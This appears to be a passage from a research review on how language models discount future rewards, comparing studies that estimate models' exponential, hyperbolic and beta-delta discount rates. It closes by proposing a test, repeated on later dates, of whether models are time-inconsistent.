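An exponential discounter would have the same discount rate in every column. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus nearly do, while the rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview fall as the delay grows. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models with high one-month rates may be accounting for the inconvenience of having to wait at all. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, partly on the grounds that keeping track of a future payment would cost the user more than $5.

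The last row shows how well this explanation fits GPT-4o. A hyperbolic curve fits these numbers much worse. If it gave 12.7 percent at one month, it would still give 12.0 percent at one year and 9.9 percent at five years, because a shallow hyperbolic curve is almost exponential over such short spans.

But a beta-delta curve with β = 0.995 and a long-run rate of 6 percent would produce the same last row, so these answers are consistent with both a fixed nuisance and a very slight present bias. Questions about larger sums could distinguish the two. At $10,000, a nuisance worth 50 cents would barely change the one-month rate, but the beta-delta rate would still be 12 percent.

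Some of the models' rates are close to ordinary interest rates, as one would expect if they treat the question as one about finance. But when Fish and colleagues specified a rate between 1 and 20 percent, the 15 models they tested chose in line with it at least 94 percent of the time. A model can evidently be coherent at any rate in this range.

Other methods give very different estimates of how patient models are. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They estimated k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve, at 0.0025 per day for the small model Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for people in a control group. At these rates, a reward loses half its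 value after a delay of 77 days for the control group, 400 days for Qwen3-4B and 625 days for the other models.

By that comparison the models are very patient. But a k of 0.0016 a day implies an annual discount rate of about 57 percent over the first month, roughly ten times the one-month rate that Fish and colleagues found for Claude 4.5 Opus. The versions of Claude may differ, and the questionnaire involves small sums, for which a fixed nuisance would matter more. Either way, treating any one of these figures as the model's own discount rate would be risky.

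The results changed even for the same model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the 27 choices, adjusting the later sum until the model switched. This gave Qwen3-4B a median k of 0.018, which makes it less patient than the human controls. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it often did not switch at all. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week because it would have the money immediately, according to its written reasoning. Real heroin users discount more steeply than other people, but when Qwen3-8B played one and wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 original questions, often mentioning recovery and self-control.

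Larger models may be steadier. When Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names across six models, the choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in implied rates. But changing the name is a much milder test than changing the persona.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models would respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money was needed for a purpose within one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose it 95 to 100 percent of the time. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on which option was presented first. It failed to connect means with ends, but a model could avoid that failure and still be inconsistent over time.

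Earlier and smaller tests vary even more:

- In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted money more steeply than people do, the reverse of what the questionnaire showed two years later.
- *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and placed the models among the most patient. Four of them had a δ above 1, meaning that they gave later money more weight than earlier money. The study says this makes no economic sense, but an agent with such weights would be perfectly consistent.
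- Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future.
- When the researchers behind *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards sadness, several no longer reliably became more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew.

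Even a stable hyperbolic pattern in answers about money need not come from hyperbolic weights. *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model* (Noor, 2009) showed that people who do not discount at all could give the very impatient answers that experimenters record if they expect to be slightly better off soon. Suppose such a person has logarithmic benefits, consumes 100 this month and expects to consume 110 in every later month. To her, 15 now is worth as much as 16.50 in any later month. Her answers imply an annual interest rate of 214 percent for a delay of one month, 10 percent for a year and 1 percent for ten years. A language model answering as an imagined user who is short of cash would give similar answers.

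### Asking again on a later day

A model with hyperbolic discount weights is inconsistent only if it applies the same curve again from a later date, so its curve on one date does not show inconsistency. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for hyperbolic discounting by asking a model to choose between two rewards in the near future and then between two in the distant future. It counts the bias as present if the model takes the smaller, earlier reward from the near pair and the larger, later one from the distant pair. An agent that permanently fixed today's hyperbolic weights to calendar dates would give the same answers and never change its mind.

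In Halevy's terms, such a test can show that preferences are not stationary. A model with non-stationary preferences is inconsistent if it also applies the same discount curve from each new present. There is some reason to expect language models to do this. If a developer leaves a model unchanged from March to April, the same words will tend to get the same answers in both months, and "now" will mean the moment of asking each time. A model that starts every conversation afresh also has no binding date from which to measure delays instead.

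A model working on a long task, by contrast, may have its earlier plan in front of it and may treat that plan as settled. To test this, a researcher could tell a model that it is 1 March and have it choose between a reward on 1 April and a larger one on 1 May. She would then tell it that 1 April has arrived and offer the same two rewards, once with a record of its earlier choice and once without. Studies such as *Four days later in Cincinnati* have tested people for hyperbolic discounting by following them over time. With a language model the test would take minutes, but it would work only if the model treated the dates as real.

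If the model switched to the earlier reward in both versions, it would be discounting afresh from each new date. If it switched only when it had no record, its consistency would depend on that record, and erasing it would undo the binding. If it never switched, it might be an exponential discounter, or it might have tied its discount weights to calendar dates. To tell which, the researcher would have to offer it new pairs of rewards on several later dates and see whether its discount rate kept falling. The rewards should also be something other than money, or the answers may reflect only the model's estimates of interest rates.
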